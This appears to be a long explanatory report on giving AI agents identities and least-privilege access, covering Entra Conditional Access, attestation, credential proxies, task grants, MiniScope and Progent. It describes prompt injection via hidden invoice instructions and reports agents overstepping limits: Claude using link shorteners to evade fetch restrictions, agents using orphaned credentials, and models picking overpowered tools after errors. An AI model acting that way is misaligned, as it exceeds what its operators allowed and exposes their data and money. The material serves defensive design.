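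Claude Tag is an Anthropic agent that teams can call on in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why acting as the user doesn't work there. Several people may be directing the agent at once, and agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off.

Anthropic gave Claude its own account in each system. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes through a GitHub app, and queries a company's data under a service account that an administrator sets up. Permissions are set for each channel, so an engineering channel might allow access to code and a legal channel access to contracts. Public channels share one identity, while each private channel has its own. What Claude learns in a private channel does not appear in the wider workspace.

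The other systems log Claude's actions under Claude's accounts, not under the name of the person who asked. According to *Agent identity*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, a proposed code change links to the Slack conversation it came from, so an investigator can find the requester. But a data warehouse logs the query under the service account, and finding the requester probably requires Anthropic's own records.

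Anthropic acknowledges that, under this design, someone who has no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. Oasis Security argues in *Claude Tag* that a Slack invite now grants access. It gives the hypothetical example of a marketer who joins a channel for a product launch, asks how many large customers signed up last week, and gets the number from a database that nobody gave her permission to use.

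Administrators can prevent this by limiting each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. On the Enterprise plan, they can also restrict who may instruct Claude. But the same post says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start, and those teams will find it hard to stay within what the least-privileged member may see. Companies that follow Clinton's advice to grant the narrowest capability would lose some of that benefit.

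Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* supports giving the agent its own identity but objects that, in a channel, the receiving system never sees the agent's identity and the requester's together, so that system cannot refuse a request because of who made it. Curity also objects to permissions that stay in force between tasks. Like Oasis Security, Curity sells products in this field, but its criticism is fair. Anthropic has said it plans a check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's own allowed it.

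Such a check would only partly solve the problem. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, points out that an agent's identity shows who acted, but not who authorised the action or who should see the result. If the purchasing manager asks about a contract she may read, the check succeeds, but the supervisor still sees the answer.

Anthropic has since added a way to use personal accounts in channels. *Personal connectors* explains that Claude can ask the person who made a request for permission to use her connections, such as her calendar. Claude then works with her permissions, and the action is recorded under her name. Claude cannot use her connections for other people's requests or for work it starts by itself. She can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel. If she does not, an automatic check holds back content that looks sensitive, but it does not check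 whether the other members have the same access as she does.

In June, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never become an indirect route into private documents, because it involved no personal credentials. Anthropic has now replaced that guarantee with a set of safeguards, which is weaker. In return, the agent can use a person's permissions when she has asked for something and the channel's when nobody has, which fairly closely matches the two ends of Clinton's spectrum.

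### The sponsor and the technical owner

An agent with its own account needs a person responsible for it. Microsoft's identity system for agents divides this responsibility between two people. The *sponsor* is accountable for why the agent exists and decides whether it should keep its access. The *owner* handles the technical administration, including the agent's credentials and settings. For the invoice agent, the sponsor would be the head of accounts and the owner an engineer.

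The division limits each person's powers. According to Microsoft, a sponsor can disable an agent, request access for it and hand over the sponsorship, but cannot change how it signs in. The head of accounts can therefore stop the invoice agent at once, but cannot break its configuration or use its credentials to make payments in its name. Similarly, a manager decides what an employee needs, and the IT department sets up the account.

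When a company creates an agent's identity, Microsoft requires it to name a sponsor, who can say whether the agent is still useful. Naming an owner is optional, but without one, the security team may not know which engineer to call if the agent starts behaving strangely. Microsoft's security guidance recommends naming an owner for this reason, and a company would be wise to require one for any agent that handles money.

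If a person creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Microsoft usually makes the creator the sponsor. At the wholesale company that might be the engineer, who knows how the invoice agent works but not whether the accounts department still needs it. An agent can also have up to 100 sponsors, including groups, whose members all have a sponsor's rights. This provides cover when a sponsor is on holiday or leaves, but with so many people accountable, each may assume that another is paying attention.

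Making the business side accountable would be a change for many organisations. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents said security or IT teams are responsible if an agent does something unintended, and 25% said developers are. Only 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure.

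## Issuing credentials and checking the machine an agent runs on

Once an agent has an account and someone responsible for it, the company has to give the agent a credential and decide when to accept it. Companies rarely rely on an employee's credential alone. They also check the computer it comes from, which works because an employee usually has one laptop and uses it in a few places.

### What a device check shows about an employee

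The software that manages the accounts clerk's laptop reports whether the laptop encrypts its disk, has the latest updates and runs antivirus software. When she signs in, the identity provider can check this report, estimate where the request comes from and ask for her security key.

These checks make up for each other's weaknesses. A criminal who buys an employee's password still lacks her security key, and one who tricks her into approving a sign-in is still using a computer that the company does not manage. Updates make a malicious attachment less likely to work if she opens it. But malware that does get onto her laptop can act from a machine that passes every check.

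Most of these signals are missing or mean little when an agent runs on a server:

| Signal | What it shows about the clerk | What it shows about an agent on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop | She is using the company's machine | Nothing, because there is no laptop |
| Updates | Attackers cannot use old, known flaws | Something useful, if the server reports it at sign-in |
| Location | A sign-in from an unusual country is suspicious | The address of a data centre that many other customers use |
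| Second factor | She has the security key with her | The software has a second secret, probably stored beside the first |

The second factor loses the most value when the user is an agent. It protects a clerk because she remembers her password and carries her security key, so a thief rarely gets both. An agent running unattended has to supply both secrets itself, so anyone who breaks into its server can probably take both.

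In January 2026 Microsoft listed ten controls that did not apply to agent identities, including second factors, device checks, location rules and limits on session length. It explained that agents sign in without a person present and do not send the device signals that people's computers do. Microsoft has since brought back some of these checks for certain agents.

### Microsoft's Conditional Access

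Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, applies such checks through Conditional Access, which uses if-then rules such as "if someone opens the payments system, require a second factor". An employee or agent must get an access token from Entra before using a resource, and Entra applies the rules before issuing the token. Microsoft explains that each token has one subject, the identity it is for, and one audience, the resource it opens. An agent that uses both a mailbox and an order database therefore typically needs two tokens, and the rules can differ for each.

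An agent can have two types of principal in Entra: its *agent identity* and the paired user account that some systems require. If the agent works on behalf of a signed-in employee, the employee is the subject of the token instead.

| How the agent gets access | Which rules apply | What Entra can check | What the rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of an employee | Rules for that employee | Her second factor, device, location and risk | Allow, block or ask for more proof |
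| With its agent identity | Rules for agent identities | The agent's risk level | Block |
| With its own user account | Rules for agents' user accounts | Risk level, plus device and network on a managed machine | Block, or require an approved device |

An agent's risk level is an estimate of the likelihood that someone has taken over the agent. Entra can only block an agent identity, because there is nobody to ask for a second factor.

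An agent working on behalf of an employee faces the most checks, but those checks apply to the employee. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* defines location as where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. The employee could therefore pass every check at her desk while the agent runs on a badly maintained server abroad. A rule that names the agent does not help, because such rules do not cover access on behalf of an employee, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

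Entra allows every token request from an agent identity or an agent's user account unless the company has created a rule that blocks it. A token does not add to the permissions the company has given the agent, so an invoice agent with no right to open salary files still cannot open them. Microsoft's warning that a company without a blocking rule has "no enforcement boundary" for autonomous agents is therefore somewhat overstated. But the company does lack a second check that might stop someone who has stolen the agent's credential.

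The rules can only take access away. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a set of engineering notes, explains that a rule can block an agent even when its certificate, role and token would all allow the request. This lets a security team overrule the developers who set up the agent.

Microsoft tells administrators to reverse the default by blocking all agent identities and then exempting the ones they have approved. It advises them to start in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. Agents' user accounts need a separate rule. Blocking by default has become more important because every new agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, now gets an identity automatically, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. Administrators cannot opt out.

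As of early December 2026, some of these controls are finished products and others are previews. The identity platform became generally available in April, according to the release note *General Availability* (2026). The subscriptions that include Conditional Access for agents were due to follow from early July, according to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026). The device and network checks for agents' user accounts were still previews in the middle of the year. In November, Microsoft (2026) added a preview of policy plans, which let a company define a requirement once and apply it to both people and agents, and which include templates for agents.

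Conditional Access does not apply when a company uses Entra's *security defaults*, a preset package of basic protections, so a small company that relies on them has no Conditional Access rules for its agents. It also does not apply to an agent that uses an *API key*, a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, because the agent never requests a token from Entra.

### Giving an agent a managed computer

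A company can restore the device check by giving the agent a company-managed computer. Microsoft sells this as Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in June. The agent takes a cloud-hosted Windows PC from a pool, does its task and returns the PC, which the service then resets (Marcussen, 2026, *Windows 365 for Agents*). The agent signs in through a user account with no password, so nobody can guess or phish one.

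The reset makes the agent's machine safer than the clerk's laptop, which may stay infected with malware for months. If opening an invoice infects the agent's machine, the agent should still start its next task on a clean one. Microsoft is also testing PCs that agents keep between tasks, which would suit long projects but lose some of this protection.

Many agents run directly on a cloud service and have no such PC. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* warns that a rule requiring an approved device would block these agents with no way to fix the problem. Administrators can avoid this by applying the rule only to sessions that start on a device, but this exempts all other sessions. If the invoice agent should work only from a managed PC, the company probably also needs a rule that blocks the agent's account everywhere else.

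### From attestation to a key-bound token

Companies can also check a machine that is not a managed PC by using *attestation*, which is signed evidence of which software is running on which machine. They issue a credential only if the evidence is right. Booth and colleagues name SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to do this for agents. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs (workloads), and SPIRE is software that implements it.

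Suppose the wholesale company runs its invoice agent on a cloud server. The agent's software could get into the payments system in five steps:

1. **The server proves what it is.** A SPIRE helper program on the server sends the issuer evidence about the machine, such as a document signed by the cloud provider or by a security chip. The issuer checks the signature. This stops an attacker from connecting his own computer and asking for the agent's identity.

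2. **The helper checks the program.** The invoice agent's software asks the helper for an identity but does not present a password. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request, which user runs it and which package it came from. It compares the answers with entries that the company has registered. This stops the nightly backup program on the same server from getting the invoice agent's identity.

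3. **The issuer signs a short-lived identity.** This is usually a certificate that contains the agent's name and a public key. The matching private key stays on the server. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the software renews them automatically. The company therefore does not have to put a permanent password in a settings file, where someone could find it a year later.

4. **The software exchanges the identity for a token.** It presents the certificate to an authorisation server and asks for access to the payments system. The server checks the agent's permissions and issues a token for that system only. If the token leaks, a thief cannot use it to read the mailbox. (A similar exchange can pass on an employee's authority when the agent acts for her.)

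5. **The software proves that it holds a key.** An ordinary token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has a copy. With DPoP, or Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the token contains the fingerprint of a public key. For each request, the software uses the matching private key to sign a short statement with the time and the address it is contacting. The payments system rejects the request if the signature and the fingerprint do not match, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it.

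NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and limited to one audience, and notes that the standards for them already exist. It also recommends using DPoP, for people as well as programs, to protect against many kinds of token theft.

These steps protect against credential theft much better than against misuse on the agent's own server. An attacker can have the invoice agent's software sign his requests while he controls the server it runs on. DPoP's signed statement also does not cover the contents of a request, such as the payment amount or the supplier's account number.

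The issuer becomes a valuable target because anyone who controls it can create an identity for any agent. If an engineer registers the wrong program as the invoice agent, the issuer will give that program the agent's identity every hour. The company also still has to store an API key for any older system that accepts nothing else.

Booth and colleagues asked their readers whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how a company would enforce this. Attestation is one answer. The agent can keep the same name when it moves to a new server, but the server must pass the checks before the agent gets a certificate there. Software does all of this, so moving an agent several times a day adds little work.

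### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation shows which software is running, but not what the agent will decide. The clerk's device check has the same limit, because a healthy laptop does not show that she is honest. But for a program with fixed code, such as the nightly backup, attestation is nearly enough to predict what it will do.

The invoice agent's code mainly passes text to a model and carries out the model's replies, so the same approved software may pay a supplier correctly one day and follow an instruction hidden in an invoice the next. Attestation would succeed both times. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) similarly warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions, although it also recommends cryptographic identities.

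The evidence may not cover everything that determines the agent's behaviour. Many companies use a model that runs on the provider's servers, and attestation of the company's own server shows only that the agent's software is there, not which model answers it. A persistent agent's notes also change from day to day and are usually not part of the program that the helper checks. A company could include a fingerprint of the agent's instructions and settings to catch unauthorised changes, but it would still not know whether the model will follow the instructions.

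Attestation is still worth having. When a company sees a strange payment, attestation makes it easier to rule out that someone else's software used the agent's credential, so investigators can concentrate on what the real agent read and did.

### A laptop, a company sandbox and a provider's platform

How much of this a company can do depends on where the agent runs. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the software inside it can reach.

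| | Employee's laptop | Company's cloud sandbox | Provider's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the machine | The employee and the IT department | The company | The provider |
| What the agent can easily reach | Her files, browser and saved sign-ins | What the company puts there | The services the company connects |
| What the company can check | The state of the laptop | The machine and its software, by attestation | Settings, logs and the provider's audit reports |
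| Main weakness | The agent can pass for the employee | The company has to build and maintain it | The company has to trust the provider |

An employee's laptop is the most convenient place to run an agent and usually the hardest to control. NIST warns that an agent running under an employee's local account can impersonate her and use all her access. This undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to show that a particular person took an action. Local agents also tend to keep long-lived keys in files on the laptop, and the company has no central list of them. Willison's coding agent could open his browser because it was running on his computer.

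NIST expects people to keep using local agents anyway, partly because many developers prefer to work on their own machines. It recommends running these agents in a tightly controlled container or other sandbox, where they can execute code and commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

Companies can also check employees' devices for agents they have not approved. In a Microsoft preview, a laptop with an unapproved AI application fails the device check, and Conditional Access then blocks the laptop from company data. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, describes this as the same process that companies already use to check encryption and operating system versions, extended to installed agents.

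KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* reports that the preview blocks the whole laptop even when the agent is not running, so an employee who installs one forbidden application out of curiosity could lose access to her email and files. The preview also misses code editor extensions, standalone programs and agents installed through the package manager npm. These are common ways to install coding agents, which are among the agents a company would most want to find. KBY sensibly suggests using the preview to see what staff have installed before using it to block anything.

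A company's own cloud sandbox allows the most thorough checks, because the company chooses the machine and the software and can require attestation for both. A small wholesaler may not have the engineers to run one well. It can use a platform whose provider runs most of the sandbox, but it then depends on the provider's description of how the sandbox operates. For many small companies, that is probably still safer than configuring their own sandbox badly.

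Some agents use two of these places at once. Clinton writes that in remote sessions of Claude Cowork, the agent runs in a temporary sandbox on machines that Anthropic manages. It uses a desktop application on the employee's computer to open files or use the browser there. A company that approves the remote sandbox must also decide how much of the employee's computer the agent may reach.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

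Even a short-lived token is useful to an attacker until it expires. Clinton's principle is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold "a credential worth stealing". In Cowork's remote sessions, the tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox. When the agent searches a mailbox, its software sends the request to a *reverse proxy*, a server between the sandbox and the mailbox. The proxy adds the real token, forwards the request and returns the result.

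Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to find every password and token on the machine and send them to an outside address. An agent that follows the instruction will find no tokens for those services. The same arrangement protects against accidental leaks, since an agent cannot copy a token it never had into a log or a message.

But the agent can still ask the proxy to do anything it allows. If the agent follows the hidden instruction to prepare a payment to a new bank account, the proxy will add the token to that request too. The proxy stops the attacker from taking the credential and using it elsewhere, but the limits in the payments system have to stop the false payment. A proxy can help if it also refuses certain actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

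A second proxy can control where the agent sends data. In Cowork's remote sessions, all traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot change or avoid, and the proxy forwards it only to approved destinations. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection. If an attacker persuades the agent to collect a list of customers, the proxy still won't forward it to the attacker's server, because that server isn't an approved destination.

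The invoice agent's list of approved destinations could be very short: the mailbox, the order database, the payments system and the model provider. An agent that does research on the open web needs a much longer list, and each addition gives an attacker another possible route. Attackers can also send stolen data through approved destinations. If the invoice agent may send email, an attacker can have it send the customer list through the company's own mail server. Clinton therefore recommends letting an agent that reads untrusted content write drafts but send them only after a person has reviewed them.

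The limit should be outside the agent's control. In one of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A proxy that checks the final destination of every connection should catch this, because the shortened link eventually leads to an address not on the list. The company running the agent also has to test the proxy from inside the sandbox, because a configuration mistake like the one behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents can leave the agent with open access to the internet.

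Anthropic uses similar isolation for the internal agent that writes more than half of the company's submitted code. Coding agents are risky to host because they run programs they have just written and often install software from the internet. Anthropic runs them on temporary virtual machines, separate from the keys and accounts of its live systems. Malicious software that an agent installs therefore cannot take those keys from the machine and can run there only briefly.

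Anything that leaves a temporary machine can still do harm after the machine is gone. A proposed code change could contain a malicious line, so a person at Anthropic reviews the code before it is merged. A persistent agent also has to store its notes outside the temporary machine. If it copied an attacker's instruction into those notes, it may read the instruction again on a clean machine the next day.

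### Old faults with credentials

Many companies do not yet take these precautions. The password sharing that NIST warned about in August happens at home and at work, although security teams have always advised against it. Sharing passwords is especially harmful in payments and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who did something.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets agents ask a person for more information during a task. This is useful when an instruction is unclear, but NIST points out that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. The MCP specification advises against using it for sensitive information.

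NIST's second warning is about *static credentials*, which stay the same for months or years. Giving an agent an API key is often the quickest way to get a trial working, but the key does not prove who is using it and often gives access to everything a service offers. People leave such keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. A key given to an agent that runs for ten minutes may keep working for years.

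All of these mistakes also occur with people and ordinary programs, and NIST concludes that the main remedy is to apply existing standards properly. Microsoft similarly warns that identity problems left unfixed today will become problems with agents. It reports that 57% of organisations still use sign-in methods for staff that attackers can phish. Microsoft sells products that address this, but its argument is sound, because a company that has not found the old keys in its shared folders will still have them there when its agents arrive.

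Old faults such as static keys become harder to fix as the number of agents grows. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. Registration does not show that an agent is active or has access to anything important, but if even a small share used static keys, there would be a great many to find and replace.

Agents may also use forgotten credentials that staff and ordinary software would leave alone. A clerk who comes across a password in an old settings file will usually ignore it, and the backup program will never read the file. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may read the file and try the password. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access. A forgotten key that was fairly safe because nobody was looking for it becomes less safe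 once an agent can read the folder it is in.

A commenter on NIST's post wrote that people take these shortcuts because nothing else gets an agent running as quickly, and that guidance alone will not change this. The commenter works for a company that sells an alternative, but the point is probably right. Many engineers will paste in a permanent key if getting a short-lived identity for a new agent takes three weeks and two forms, but they have little reason to if it takes five minutes.

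## Setting roles and task limits

After a system accepts an agent's credential, it must decide which requests to allow. For employees, companies mostly do this through roles. An agent can hold a role too, but a role grants access for a whole job, and an agent usually needs much less access for its current task.

### Why a clerk's role is too broad

Role-based access control consists of three sets and two relations. The sets are the principals *U*, the roles *R* and the permissions *P*, where a permission is an operation on a kind of resource, such as reading orders. The relation *UA* lists which principals hold which roles, and the relation *PA* lists which permissions belong to which roles. A principal *u* has a permission *p* if at least one role connects them:

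*u* has *p* if there is a role *r* with (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA* and (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA*

The benefit of roles is mostly administrative. If five clerks each need 60 permissions, an administrator who assigns them individually has to maintain 300 entries. With a shared role there are 65, made up of 60 permissions for the role and five clerk assignments. When a clerk leaves, the administrator deletes one assignment. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the role-based model to the 1990s, when companies needed a way to manage access for large numbers of staff.

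Neither relation mentions a task. The clerk has the same permissions whether she is paying one invoice or closing the year's accounts. The wholesale company's figures might look like this (they are invented):

| | Permissions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's role contains | 60 | Issuing refunds, adding suppliers, exporting the order list |
| The clerk uses in an ordinary month | 24 | Reading orders, preparing payments, correcting an address |
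| The agent needs for one invoice | 5 | Reading the email, the order and the supplier's record; preparing a payment; passing a doubtful invoice to the clerk |

The clerk has the other 36 permissions because she may need one when she covers for a colleague, and asking the IT department for it could take her half a day. An agent's software can request a permission and get an answer in seconds, so the company gains little by granting it in advance.

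The company could create a separate role for the agent with only the five permissions. This is worth doing, but "read orders" still covers every order in the database. If there are 9,000 on file, the agent can read all of them, even when the invoice it is paying concerns only one. A role for each invoice would solve this, but the company would need 400 new roles a day.

Access limits can also be too strict. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) treats refusing access that a task needs as a failure of least privilege, just like granting too much. An invoice agent that cannot read the supplier's record cannot check the bank account, so the clerk has to do the work herself.

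### Role, attributes and task grant

A better arrangement keeps the agent's role and adds two more checks. The role sets a ceiling on what the agent can ever do. *Attribute-based access control* adds conditions, by deciding each request from facts about the agent, the resource and the circumstances. A *task grant* then opens only what the present task needs, and it ends with the task. A request has to pass all three checks, so an extra layer can never give the agent more access. (If the agent is acting for the clerk, her own permissions are a further limit.)

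| Layer | Rule for the invoice agent | How often the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Role | May read the invoice mailbox, orders and supplier records, prepare payments and pass invoices to the clerk | A few times a year |
| Attributes | Finance has approved the agent, its server has passed attestation, and the day's payments are below $20,000 | Rarely, but the system checks the facts at each request |
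| Task grant | May read this email and order 7731, and prepare one payment of up to $640 to the supplier's account on file | With every invoice |

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a similar design for companies, with role ceilings, a classifier that identifies what the agent is doing, and a list of forbidden combinations.

The security of a task grant depends on where its details come from. If the software copied the bank account from the invoice, a fraudster could put his own account in the grant. The order number has to come from the invoice, but the amount and the account can come from the company's database. A fraudster who quoted somebody else's order number would then only cause a payment to a real supplier for a real order. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same general distinction between using a document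 to inform a decision and treating it as authorization for that decision.

For the attribute layer, Microsoft suggests recording each agent's approval status, with example values of New, In_Review, HR_Approved, Finance_Approved and IT_Approved. The wholesale company could use Conditional Access to block every agent from the payments system unless its status is Finance_Approved. Without such labels, rules can cover all agents, all agents built from one template, or individual agents by name. A company with three agents can write rules for each one, but a company with 300 will probably apply the same rules to all of them, so an unreviewed agent will be treated the same as one that has passed every check.

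An approval status records a past review. If an engineer replaces the agent's model, the status stays Finance_Approved until somebody changes it. The company could reset the status to In_Review at each upgrade, which would stop the agent until finance had reviewed it again. It should also prevent engineers from approving agents they build.

### Taking a tool away

The simplest way to stop an agent from doing something is to leave the action off its tool list. If the invoice agent has no tool for editing supplier records, its model cannot call one, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. This suits actions the agent never needs.

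Many agents have far more tools than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues.

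Hiding the other 38 tools would help, but the token would keep the same permissions. An agent that can run its own code and read the token could use it to contact GitHub directly. The company therefore has to restrict the token's permissions as well as the tool list.

Limiting an agent's tools also does not control how it uses the ones it has. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common frameworks for building agents let developers limit which tools an agent has, but do not check by default whether each call is allowed. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns against relying on the agent's judgement without an independent check at the tool.

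*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to apply least privilege. For the invoice agent they would be:

- **Tool list.** The agent has no tool for editing suppliers.
- **Step.** It cannot prepare a payment before it has found a matching order.
- **Arguments.** The payment can go only to the account on file.
- **Data returned.** The order search leaves out customers' addresses.
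- **Delegation.** A sub-agent that reads invoices cannot prepare payments.

Standard access tokens are poor at restricting arguments. An OAuth token carries *scopes*, named bundles of permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension, can include such details, but each call then needs its own authorisation, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step. For now, the wholesale company would probably do better to put the rule about bank accounts in the payments system itself.

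### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

Writing a task grant by hand for each of 400 invoices would take longer than paying them. Researchers have therefore built systems that derive the limits automatically. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the scopes that services such as Gmail already publish. Their system works in five steps:

1. It arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, it goes above the other.
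2. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. The user approves any scopes that the agent does not yet have, for one use, for the session or permanently.
5. A checker outside the agent compares each call with the approved scopes. It adds the user's real credential only if the call fits.

In step 3, the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

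Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that every call in the plan has at least one selected scope that allows it. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real applications, using requests written by a language model. They compared the solver with models that chose the scopes themselves. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. The comparison counted the solver's own answer as correct, so no model could outscore it, but the models' tendency to choose too much access is still informative. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

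The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were described as read-only, but their permissions included changing and deleting emails and events. These findings are a year old and the connectors may have changed, but they show that even large developers request more access than their products need.

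MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs. If a hidden instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, the solver includes permission to delete, and the user has to notice it. MiniScope also can't set limits finer than the service's scopes. It could restrict the invoice agent to preparing payments, but couldn't ensure that those payments go to the right bank account.

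There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose the order database offers one permission for all of a supplier's orders and another for all of this month's orders. Either would cover order 7731, and neither contains the other, so the company has to decide which extra access is more acceptable. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solver's answer is unique.

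### Progent: rules that change during a task

An agent often cannot tell at the start what it will need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by changing the rules as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools. They allow one action, which is to search for that email. The model has not yet read any outside material, so an attacker cannot have influenced it.
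2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages in the user's Slack. The model proposes new rules that also allow reading emails and posting to Slack.
3. A solver compares the two sets of rules. The new rules allow calls that the old ones did not, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. This change only removes options, so it takes effect at once.
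5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email. The software blocks the call and tells the agent why, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A language model proposes rules for which calls the agent may make. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no call that the current rules forbid. Ordinary software compares the two sets of rules and checks every call, so an attacker who fools the model still cannot widen the agent's access without approval.

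Shi and colleagues tested a defence called Progent on two collections of prompt-injection tests, AgentDojo and ASB. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. In ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every request for wider access. With a careful human reviewer, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval.

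The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, also no longer new, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent's absolute benefit is therefore likely to be smaller with current models, although a company that handles payments would still want it.

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, but fewer when Shi and colleagues fixed the rules at the start. Those initial rules alone cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo to 2.5%, so they provided most of the protection, while later changes mainly helped the agent finish its work. With a cruder defence that removed whole tools before the task began, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. That defence could only keep or remove the tool for sending email, whereas Progent could allow email to one address.

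*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand, and that a malicious tool result could cause an update to loosen them. Progent's comparison step answers the second objection only if whoever approves the changes reviews them carefully. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules.

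### Choosing a broader tool than necessary

Even good limits leave an agent some choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents choose a powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than the task required. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the personnel records. It can use the normal form or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

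The modest tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Errors made models much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one modest tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

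An employee whose form fails to load might also look for a shortcut, but she seldom has direct access to the database. A company should therefore withhold powerful tools from its agent during routine work, especially when systems are unreliable. It should also test how the agent responds to errors, because a test in which everything works would miss most of this behaviour.

### Elastic least privilege

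Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege* to make agents use access sparingly. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan has an expiry time and draws on a budget that slowly refills. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ *h* · *w*

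where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* reflects power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which is to have read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and be able to change things or send data out, all in one session. With one of these properties *s* is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price. Giving a permission back does not help, because the agent may still remember what it read.

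In the paper's worked example, an agent has to repair a program. It borrows read access to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes and then returns both, which uses 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have required 240. In a second task, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but it cannot publish anything because that would complete the forbidden combination.

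The ban on the combination prevented the leak, and the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read. Both tasks come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they explain the idea but are not evidence that it works.

The ban would force the company to split the invoice agent's job, because the agent reads emails from strangers, sees bank details and prepares payments. One session could read the invoice and extract only the supplier, the order number and the amount. A trusted program would check that these were in the right format, and a second session would match them to an order and prepare the payment without seeing the email. This would take more work to build, but it would stop most hidden instructions from reaching the session that prepares payments.

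Elastic least privilege assumes that agents will respond to prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this assumption on the 544 scenarios and eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but nothing enforced the cost. The first call to each modest tool failed, but a second call would have worked.

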